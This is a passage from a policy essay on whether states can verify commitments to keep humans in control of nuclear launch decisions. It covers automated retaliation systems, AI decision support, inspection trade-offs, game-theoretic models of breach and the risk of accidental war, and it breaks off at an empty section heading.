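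The trigger in the North Korean law is much looser than the one Schwartz and Horowitz describe for Perimeter. The Soviet system reportedly required both signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. Under the North Korean law, any attack that puts command and control "in danger" is enough, whether or not it is nuclear. The law's separate list of conditions for nuclear use also covers imminent attacks, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. The loose wording may be deliberate, because it leaves American and South Korean planners unsure which conventional strike would set off a nuclear one.

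North Korea gained this uncertainty by publishing a sentence in a law. Outsiders do not know whether any automatic equipment exists, and the law can deter North Korea's enemies without it as long as they think somebody will follow the plan.

### Who is tempted most

The Soviet and North Korean cases both arose from the fear that an enemy could kill the leaders before they gave an order. This fear matters most where few people can authorise a launch, since a few deaths could leave the forces without orders. North Korea concentrates that authority in one man.

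Short warning times make the problem worse. In the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz present the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave leaders too little time to respond before an attack cripples the command system. Missiles would take only minutes to travel between India and Pakistan, although neither country is known to have an automated system.

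A small or exposed arsenal adds to the pressure, because a first strike might destroy much of it while officials were still deciding what to do. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and can make material for perhaps 7 to 18 more each year. The arsenal will become harder to destroy in one strike as it grows and spreads across more types of missile. But North Korea could still fear a strike on its leadership, because more missiles do not help if nobody is left to order their use.

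The United States, Britain and France have less need to automate retaliation because they keep nuclear-armed submarines at sea that could strike back after a surprise attack on land. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, includes an argument that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but Russia does. Lowther and McGiffin would disagree about the United States, but they are in a small minority. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions on nuclear use.

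A government that fears losing its leaders could also keep the promise and instead authorise certain officers to launch if the leaders are dead, as North Korea's constitution now appears to allow. But an officer might use that authority without permission. A machine may therefore appeal more to a ruler who distrusts his generals than to an elected leader.

Russia and North Korea have the clearest histories of interest in automatic retaliation, and neither has promised human control. The three Western governments that have promised it have little reason to automate launch. China is harder to place because it accepted the sentence agreed in Lima, but its arsenal is smaller than the American and Russian ones, which gives it more reason to fear a first strike.

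### Keeping a human who approves what the software recommends

States that have made commitments are more likely to be tempted by faster decision support. Agahi writes that, besides merging sensor data, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and recognise when a faulty sensor had caused an alarm. Both uses would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

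A state could gain these benefits even if it broke the commitment in secret. If software cuts the time needed to assess a warning from four minutes to one, the government has three more minutes to decide, whether or not its rival knows. Secrecy may help, because a rival that knew how the software worked could try to deceive it.

The time saved can also strengthen human control if leaders use it to question the warning. A government breaks the commitment when it saves time by shortening the human checks. It might employ fewer analysts because the software is usually right, until those who remain can do little more than press "confirm". A rival would have grounds to call that a breach only if the promise were as broad as the 2022 one.

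A state could break the commitment this way without planning to. Each reduction in checking can look like a sensible efficiency, and the officials who approve it may believe they are keeping the promise. The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Straits Times reported his proposal in September 2026 in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

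Armed forces already have evidence from conventional war that AI saves time. According to Agahi, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly reduced the time that targeting took. She also treats that war as a warning against acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, citing the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people. Nuclear planners would face the same trade-off between speed and checking, with less time and far higher stakes.

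The benefit varies by country. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that AI is less useful for early warning when the adversary has a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. The United States watches two large nuclear rivals through an extensive network of satellites and radars, so it has more to gain than a state whose main concern is one neighbour.

### AI in American, Chinese and Russian nuclear systems

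The public evidence is strongest for the United States, where officials have openly said they want AI for decision support. American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, but Agahi notes that they still rely on human operators to interpret the data and assess the threat. There is no public evidence that the United States is developing automated launch or that its operators merely approve what software recommends. Outsiders would struggle to detect such routine approval, however, because it depends on how operators behave at work.

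China reveals much less about its nuclear systems in its official statements. In September 2026 its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. He was writing about warfare in general, so his remarks show official interest in military AI but not that China uses it in nuclear command.

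Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, the Straits Times reported. Her assessment is a specialist's inference, not an official disclosure, and "nuclear-related" systems can include sensors or submarines that also serve conventional forces. The integration she describes is compatible with the promise both countries made in Lima.

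The evidence on Russia is mostly about Perimeter, which began as a network of sensors following fixed rules, long before modern machine learning. The 2018 report of its modernisation does not establish that Russia added AI. Russia may have done so, or may use AI elsewhere in its nuclear command, but no official Russian statement supports either conclusion.

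## Could other states tell whether the commitment is being kept?

Other states would find it very hard to tell whether the commitment is being kept. They can count a rival's missiles from space, but satellites can't show whether a person or a program decides how to respond to a warning. Closer checks are possible in principle, but they would expose the systems that governments guard most carefully. A promise not to automate launch is easier to trust than one about decision support, where states are more tempted to cheat and there is weaker evidence of whether they comply.

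### Why counting missiles was easier

The treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons covered large physical objects. Under some treaties, the two sides checked on each other with satellites and presumably spies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Under others, it says, each side also reported the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other confirmed the report with satellites, radar tracking of test flights and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it, according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

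Better instruments have solved some hard verification problems in arms control. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts on either side could check the readings themselves. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent because nobody can yet measure a system and establish in advance that it will not behave harmfully. Researchers are trying to work out what the computations inside neural networks mean, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

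Human control over nuclear weapons is especially hard to check. A command bunker looks the same from above whether its computers advise an officer or act without her. An inspector who examined a program on Monday would not know what was running on Friday, because a technician can install new software in minutes, whereas a new missile silo takes months to dig. The software also runs on some of a military's most secret systems, which are kept secret because an enemy who understood them could try to prevent retaliation.

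"Human control" describes a procedure. Two countries could run identical code on identical machines, and one could keep a broad promise while the other broke it because its analysts had stopped looking at the raw data. To detect this, inspectors would have to watch people at work, ideally in a crisis. They would also need an agreed definition of a breach, which states still lack. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

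### The transparency-security trade-off

A government could prove its good faith by letting its rival inspect what it is doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this, even though arms control would save them a lot of money, because inspectors who can confirm compliance usually learn other things too, which the inspecting state could use in a war.

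One model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. A deal between them must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the monitored state is better off complying (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). More intrusive monitoring makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

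The condition for deterring secret cheating can be written as:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period (λ) times the gain if it does (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the term in square brackets is the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons appear or because monitoring (τ) catches the attempt before it succeeds. The factor δ discounts the future. When temptation is low, a small τ is enough to deter cheating, and satellites and spies may provide it without inspectors.

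Coe and Vaynman do not apply their model to NC3. The model assumes that everyone knows at once when a state has finished arming, which fits NC3 poorly. A state could keep an automated launch system secret even after completing it, so a cheater faces less risk of exposure than the formula implies. But a secret system cannot frighten anyone into backing down, so G is smaller too. For the United States, Britain and France, which have little use for automated launch, G may be close to zero, and their rivals would need little evidence to believe that they were keeping the commitment. G is larger for faster decision support, which works just as well in secret.

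The security requirement is severe in either case. Coe and Vaynman point out that the danger of an inspection depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspected. In NC3, almost everything an inspector would need to see is itself secret. To confirm that people must approve a launch, she would have to learn who they are, where they sit, how long they take and which links carry their orders. A rival could use the same information to plan a strike on the leadership. The states with the strongest motive to automate, such as those with small arsenals and one man in charge, have the most to fear from such a strike. They are therefore the least likely to allow inspections, even though they are the states others would most like to inspect.

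A state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, according to Coe and Vaynman, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. A rival could therefore infer very little about whether a state was cheating from its refusal to open NC3 to inspectors.

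### Why software is harder to inspect than a reactor

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It looks at how easily an outsider can distinguish each technology's military use from its civilian use, and at how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which the paper calls integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets in the process when the technology is more integrated.

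Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states have managed to limit them. Nuclear technology is harder to recognise, because a reactor programme can conceal a weapons programme, but it is specialised enough for states to tolerate intrusive inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where almost no agreements have emerged. They expect military AI to fall into it, because the signs of a system's purpose are in its source code, and disclosing the code might reveal much else.

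Their argument needs some adapting for NC3, where every use is military. A rival must instead distinguish permitted software from forbidden software, and the two can be almost identical. The same model that ranks options for a general could pass its first choice directly to a launch computer.

Integration with the rest of the armed forces varies more. A machine built only to launch missiles after the leaders are dead is, like nuclear technology, hard to identify but largely separate from other forces. Warning and assessment software is different, because the same satellites, radars and networks often serve conventional forces. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking all its forces, which relies on AI to interpret incoming data, includes plans to bring in NC3. An inspector who examined that software could learn about American conventional operations as well as nuclear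 ones. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, AI decision support falls squarely in the dead zone, while automated launch may lie just outside it.

### The possible evidence, from weakest to strongest

The table below ranks seven kinds of evidence by how much they could establish if they worked as intended.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would reveal to a rival | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
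| Declarations | That a government accepts the principle in public | Almost nothing | Exist |
| Published doctrine and law | What officials are supposed to do | The outline of the chain of command | Exist, in varying detail |
| Exchanges on testing practice | How a state tests its AI and what it means by human control | Known weaknesses of its systems | Proposed |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | What happens in practice | Whatever the source has seen | Exist |
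| Demonstrations of human-operated interlocks | That one route to launch requires a human act | The steps and timing of a launch | Interlocks exist, but showing them to rivals as proof is only an idea |
| Inspection of hardware | Which machines are connected to the launch system | Sites and network layouts | Exists for nuclear weapons, proposed for AI |
| Cryptographic proofs about code | That a particular program has a stated property | In theory, little else | Proposed |

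The Arms Control Association finds that all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have now made some statement in favour of human control. Russia has joined none of the shared texts, but it stated in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (unofficial translation). Russia's statement is more a description of current practice than a commitment to maintain it.

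A state that intends to cheat can lie in its declaration, and even an honest declaration can be hard to interpret. The Trump administration's May 2026 version of the American pledge promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but omits the word "critical", which appeared in the 2022 version. The change may have been meant to widen the promise or only to shorten the sentence. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima showed that both countries had the same intent, but he would not call it an agreement.

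Published doctrine and law are harder to fake than a summit statement, because officials train by doctrine and legislators can question them about it. For example, Su and colleagues report that India has published the structure of its Nuclear Command Authority, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council provides advice. Outsiders therefore know who is supposed to decide, but not what software helps to prepare the advice. A government that wanted to cheat could leave the published text unchanged and issue a secret order.

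States could compare how they test AI before using it in nuclear systems. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes options ranging from an official announcing that the United States will develop testing standards and be bound by them, to several countries agreeing on standards and letting inspectors check them. The study drew on a table-top exercise and discussions with specialists. Technical participants thought that states could be open about standards without giving away sensitive methods.

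In these talks, each side would at least have to explain what it means by human control. But an enemy could also learn from a record of failed tests how to deceive the system. A state could cheat by handing over an excellent manual and ignoring it, or by testing one version and installing another. Technical work has preceded a political deal before. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a Group of Scientific Experts that spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He adds that AI is moving too fast to take that long again.

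Intelligence and whistleblowers are the only existing sources that can reveal what people do at work. An officer could report that her colleagues approve every alert without reading it, which satellite images would not show. Baker writes that inspectors looking for secret nuclear facilities also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet Perimeter system came from former officers.

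Getting a tip from such sources depends heavily on luck. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Coe and Vaynman it was discovered only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A cheater can limit the number of people who know. A state that receives a tip may be unable to publish it without exposing its source. A government that is already suspicious can also misread the absence of tips. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they had not expected to find much because Iraq was skilled at concealment.

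A government could invite a rival's experts to watch a crew operate an interlock, a device that blocks a step until somebody performs a required action, such as turning a key. The best-known example is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Su and colleagues cite these links as a precedent for cooperation between nuclear-armed states. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for technical talks on a related idea, automated "firebreaks".

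A demonstration could show that one route to launch requires human action, but not that every route does. The Soviet Perimeter system was a backup to the normal chain of command, so a visitor who watched crews turn their keys in 1986 would have learned nothing about it. An interlock also doesn't prove that the person who turned the key exercised any judgement. And the visitor could learn from the crew's timing how much time an enemy has to interrupt a launch.

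Most proposals for inspecting AI concern the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that, with a good deal of preparation, states could reduce the problems of checking these chips to a level they managed in nuclear arms control. He thinks secrecy need not rule this out, because the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But an enemy cannot learn how to stop a base's launch orders just from knowing where the base is. A program that filters sensor data may also need far less computing power than training a large model does, so there might be no large data centre to watch.

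In NC3, inspectors might do better to check the wiring for any connection between the computers that assess warnings and the equipment that transmits launch orders. That is a physical fact, like the number of missiles on a submarine, but inspectors could confirm it only for the day of their visit. A technician could reconnect the cable afterwards, or the government could keep the real system at an undeclared site. Baker finds that early nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although the stronger systems that followed have no known major failures.

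The inspected state would also worry that inspectors might leave malicious software behind. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges even though they were not connected to outside networks. Past treaties reduced this kind of risk by restricting where inspectors could go and for how long. Vaynman and Volpe note that inspections under the INF Treaty ended after a fixed period, and the parties then relied on their own intelligence.

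Permanent monitoring would detect a reconnected cable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed to verify how AI chips are used in data centres might be adapted for military systems. If the devices could only verify compliance, not enforce it, a state could stop the checks and break its commitment at any time. The arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind to a breach by the other.

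Better monitoring tools can make an agreement harder to reach, because they can expose more than the inspected state meant to share. Daley, writing about AI training rather than nuclear command, warns that analysts can draw unintended conclusions from apparently harmless compliance records, and that AI makes them better at it. They might, for instance, use a log of human approvals in a command centre to work out when a country raises its alert level. The inspected state would then offer less data, the other side would be less sure of compliance, and its sceptics would demand more access.

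A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In principle, a government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a program and then prove, while keeping the code secret, that the program with that fingerprint never issues a launch order without an operator's input. Wehsener and colleagues mention zero-knowledge review as a possible tool, along with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. A cruder alternative is to share the material itself. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes inspections that would cover a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), code, training data and logs, with some privacy protection.

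Even if a state proved what its code does, a rival would need access to the hardware to confirm that the machine in the bunker runs that code. The state could also wire in another machine beside it. The "operator's input" could come from a script that imitates a keystroke, or from an officer who always says yes. According to Daley, researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system that a hostile state is trying to defeat.

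### What a clean inspection is worth

Even if two states agreed on an inspection, a clean result might change few minds. Suppose a government believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has broken the commitment. The inspection catches 30 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where the rival has complied. These figures are invented for illustration, as nobody has tried such an inspection. In 1,000 cases of this kind, the results would look like this:

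| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has broken the commitment | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Rival has kept it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 clean results, 140 come from cheaters, so the chance of a breach after a clean inspection is about 16 per cent. That is only about four points lower than before the inspection, because most cheaters also pass. To get that reduction, the government let foreigners into its own command posts in return for access to its rival's.

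An alarm has a much larger effect, raising the estimated chance of a breach from 20 to 60 per cent. But 40 of the 100 alarms are false, so a government that treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse its rival 40 times. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a breach but never reports one that did not happen. False alarms are likely when the commitment is to human control, because an inspector who sees an analyst approve an alert in four seconds may have seen either a breach or an experienced analyst dealing with an obvious case of solar glare.

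Repeated inspections would help if each had an independent chance of finding a breach. Five clean results in a row would then reduce the estimated probability of a breach to about 5 per cent. In practice, a hiding place that worked once will probably work again, so later inspections would reduce the probability by less than this calculation assumes. One clean result from an inspection that caught 90 per cent of breaches would bring it below 3 per cent, but that inspection would need access that the security requirement rules out.

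Governments have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, because neither the arithmetic nor the technology can determine it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors. Opponents of a human control agreement could similarly reject almost any inspection as inadequate, because it would always miss some way to cheat.

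### When a commitment helps without proof

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) holds that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the means of verifying compliance. By that standard, the existing commitments on human control are very weak. The usual reply is that these commitments are confidence-building measures, which can be useful without proof of compliance.

The reply is convincing for measures that each side can test by using them. A government can find out whether a hotline works by calling it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends regular hotline tests and new notification arrangements for exercises that involve autonomous systems, and notes that many such steps can go ahead without a comprehensive treaty. A missed notification is easy to notice and does limited harm.

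Vaynman and Volpe suggest something similar for technologies in the dead zone. States that cannot verify what a rival possesses could agree on how to behave and watch the effects. They concede that nobody can then respond to a violation until the damage is done. That may be tolerable for dangerous manoeuvres by drones, but with automated launch the first visible effect could be a nuclear strike.

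A promise of human control can be useful without verification if the state making it has its own reasons to keep it and other states do not take risks that would be reckless if it were false. The Western powers, for example, have their own reasons not to automate launch, so their promise gives others accurate information about their intentions. A government that responds by opening talks while keeping its submarines on patrol loses little if it has been deceived.

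A state would lose far more from a rival's broken promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches if it had planned conventional strikes on the rival's command posts, expecting a person there to recognise them as conventional and hold back. If the rival had secretly automated its retaliation, those strikes could start a nuclear war. Governments now have no evidence that would justify relying on the promise to that extent.

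## What would a breach cost, and when is that cost enough?

Breaking a commitment to human control could harm a state in two ways. If others found out, rivals might copy it, partners might stop cooperating, and its own citizens might object. Even if nobody found out, the state might run a higher risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. A small chance of discovery can be enough to make compliance the better choice in calm times. But leaders care less about future cooperation in a crisis, so even a high chance of discovery may not deter them, leaving their own fear of an accident as the main restraint.

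### Costs that others impose

No court or police force can make a nuclear-armed state keep an agreement. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control, and one party's breach can give the others a reason to break the agreement too.

If a state broke its promise by automating its launches and a rival copied it, the first state would face the risk that the rival's software would mistake one of its missile tests for an attack. But the rival might not copy it. The United States has known about the Soviet Perimeter system since the 1990s, yet there is no public evidence that it has built a similar system. Rivals are more likely to copy faster decision support, which their armed forces want anyway.

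The less cooperation a state has, the less it could lose by breaching an agreement. New START has expired and no date has been set for the dialogue announced in Shenzhen, so a government considering a breach in late 2026 would mostly risk cooperation it hoped to have later.

A government caught cheating would also have a harder time getting others to trust its other promises, especially those nobody can check. This matters most to states that have worked to look responsible, such as India. The vague wording of the commitments limits the damage, because the accused government can say it reads the text differently. Russia and North Korea have joined none of the shared texts, so they have fewer commitments they could be caught breaking.

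At home, the cost depends on the kind of breach. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that an elected leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war could expect to lose power quickly. It cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". The article is a commentary and the figure is about AI in general, but the argument is plausible for a leader who openly automates launch. Voters can't punish a leader for a secret system until someone reveals it, and few would notice if a command centre employed fewer analysts to check its alerts. Authoritarian rulers have less to fear from public criticism, but the article argues that they are even less willing to hand over important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

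### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether these costs are needed depends on how much a state wants to breach the agreement while its rival complies. In a game theory model of this choice, two states each decide whether to comply or breach. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If both breach, each gets P. If only one breaches, it gets T and the state that complied gets S.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
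|---|---|---|
| The state breaches while its rival complies (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both comply (R) | 4 | 4 |
| Both breach (P) | 2 | 2 |
| The state complies while its rival breaches (S) | 1 | 1 |

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) gives the order of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S. Applied to an agreement between two states, T is a state's payoff when it breaches and its rival complies, R when both comply, P when both breach, and S when it complies and its rival breaches. If these payoffs are 5, 4, 2 and 1, a state gets 5 instead of 4 by breaching when its rival complies, and 2 instead of 1 when its rival breaches. Both states therefore breach and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would have got if both had complied.

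In the assurance game, or stag hunt, the payoff from mutual compliance (R) is larger than the payoff from cheating a compliant rival (T), so a state breaches only if it expects its rival to breach. Evidence that the rival is complying can therefore be enough to sustain an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which discusses a race to build superintelligent AI, points out that verification doesn't change the payoffs, since each side would still defect if the other did, but gives each side confidence that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence is not enough, because a state that is sure of its rival's compliance still gains by cheating unless a penalty outweighs the benefit.

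Cutting human checks to speed up decision support resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because the minutes saved are useful to a state whether or not its rival has saved them too. A ruler who fears that an enemy will kill him before he can give an order sees a similar incentive to automate launch secretly.

The United States, Britain and France have submarines that could retaliate without automated launch, so for them the choice to automate is closer to an assurance game. Cooperation may be even easier than in that game, since they might prefer human control even if a rival automated, as the American response to Perimeter suggests. China may be in a similar position. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is modest evidence, because a government is unlikely to advertise its most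 secret projects.

Openly automating launch is closer to the game of chicken than to either of those games, so a state that sees its rival automate has a reason to hold back instead of automating too.

### When compliance pays

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today can lose others' cooperation for years. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about AI companies, notes that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make its payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. The calculation below shows how likely detection must be for that to happen.

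Suppose two states comply until one detects a breach by the other, and then both stop cooperating for good. A state that breaches for one period gains T − R. Its rival detects the breach with probability q, in which case the state receives P instead of R from the next period on.

The state cares less about later periods than about the present one. The weight it gives to the next period is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent as much as the same payoff this year, and a payoff the year after counts for 81 per cent. Added up over all future periods, the loss of R − P is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

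q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Solving for q gives the chance of detection needed in each period:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice in every period. Coe and Vaynman's formula was about a state racing to finish a weapon, whereas this state keeps benefiting from the breach, and its rival gets another chance to discover it each year.

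The payoffs in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a breach would be worth to a real government.

| Situation | T | R | P | δ | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | About 6% |
| Crisis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Calm, with a larger gain from cheating | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | About 22% |
| Crisis, with a larger gain from cheating | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | No rate is enough |
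| Calm, with little cooperation to lose | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.9 | About 22% |
| Accident risk cancels the gain | 4 | 4 | 2 | Any | None |

The first result is encouraging. If a period is a year, a state facing the required 6 per cent chance of detection would have a better than even chance of hiding its breach for a decade. It would still do no better by cheating, because the loss after detection, though small in any one year, would last. No one knows whether the real chance of detection is above or below 6 per cent. Detection would come mostly from intelligence and whistleblowers. The fifth row shows that a state with little cooperation to lose would need much closer watching.

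In a crisis, it takes a stronger deterrent to keep a state from cheating, just as the existing deterrent gets weaker. Leaders who doubt that their government will survive the month have little reason to protect next year's talks, so δ falls. The chance of detection also falls, because a rival with a 6 per cent chance of noticing a breach within a year has almost no chance of noticing it within a week. In the fourth row, the formula gives 200 per cent as the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, so a state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

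A government could not build an automated launch system in a week, though. In a crisis it could only switch on one it had built earlier, or tell its analysts to stop double-checking alerts. A commitment that prevents construction in calm years therefore also removes the temptation to switch on such a system in a crisis. It does not stop a government from skipping checks, because that takes only one order.

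Even when the condition holds, compliance is only one of the stable outcomes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI, and finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where cooperation could work, because each government will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Three doubtful assumptions

The formula treats a state as one person with one set of payoffs. But the commander who cuts the number of analysts gets the savings, while the foreign ministry loses the cooperation if a rival discovers the change. The commander may never have read the commitment. If a series of small decisions reduces the checks, nobody weighs T against R, so the threat of punishment deters nobody. In that case, rules inside the armed forces would help more than a rival's warnings.

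A second assumption is that the rival will end cooperation and never resume it. In Gan's model, a government responds to cheating by restarting AI development when recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. The closest equivalent in nuclear command would be for the rival to automate its own launches, but a cheater could reasonably doubt that it would, because automation would put the rival in more danger of an accidental war. Breaking off talks is a more believable response, but the injured state would lose the talks too, so it would have a reason to relent. If it resumed cooperation after three years, the chance of detection needed in the calm case would rise from about 6 to about 21 per cent.

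The other side also needs time to respond to a breach. In Gan's example, when a country first pauses its AI development, a rival that secretly continues would need 12 months to catch up. Two years into the pause, the rival would need less than six months, because growth in computing power makes catching up faster. A government that discovered a rival's automated launch system in peacetime could change its war plans, but during a crisis it might have only hours to respond.

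The third assumption is that both states agree on what a breach is. If they don't, one may punish the other for conduct the other considers compliant. Suppose a state that keeps its promise still faces a 5 per cent chance each year that its rival will wrongly accuse it and end cooperation. Compliance is then worth less, because the state may lose the benefits of cooperation anyway. To still deter a breach, the chance of detecting a real one would have to rise from 6 to 13 per cent in the calm case, and from 50 to about 58 per cent in the crisis. Vague wording in an agreement makes wrongful accusations more likely, so it weakens the reason to comply.

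### The risk of accidental war

An accident can hurt a state that cheats even if nobody discovers the breach, unlike the penalties that others impose. Suppose that cheating brings an extra point each year (T = 5 and R = 4), and that the state would lose 1,000 points in an accidental nuclear war. If cheating adds one chance in 1,000 of such a war each year, the expected loss is one point, which cancels the gain. T falls to 4, the same as R, so the state has no reason to cheat even if its rival could never find out. Only the risk added by cheating counts, because systems run by people can fail too.

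False alarms are the main evidence that the added risk is real. People caught an American false alarm in 1979. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war. It warns that a military that trusted its software completely might employ fewer watch officers or none, so that no one would be there to stop a false alarm as Petrov did.

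These cases show that warning systems fail and that people have caught the failures, but not how often an automated system would have started a war. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have doubted it too. Neither system used machine learning. A few alarms that never led to a launch cannot give a reliable annual probability, so the one in 1,000 above is only an example.

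Keeping a person in the chain reduces the risk only if that person is prepared to disagree with the machine. The same article describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system for problems. People without an automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were entirely reliable. The article also cites a deadly military case from 2003, when American forces fired on their own side because they put too much trust in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe.

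Better software could also lower the risk of an accident, because it does not get tired or angry and can leave more time to question a warning. Decision-support software could therefore raise or lower that risk, depending on whether a state uses the extra time to check warnings or relies on the software and checks less. Automated launch more clearly raises the risk, because it removes the last person who could notice an error.

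### The King's College London study

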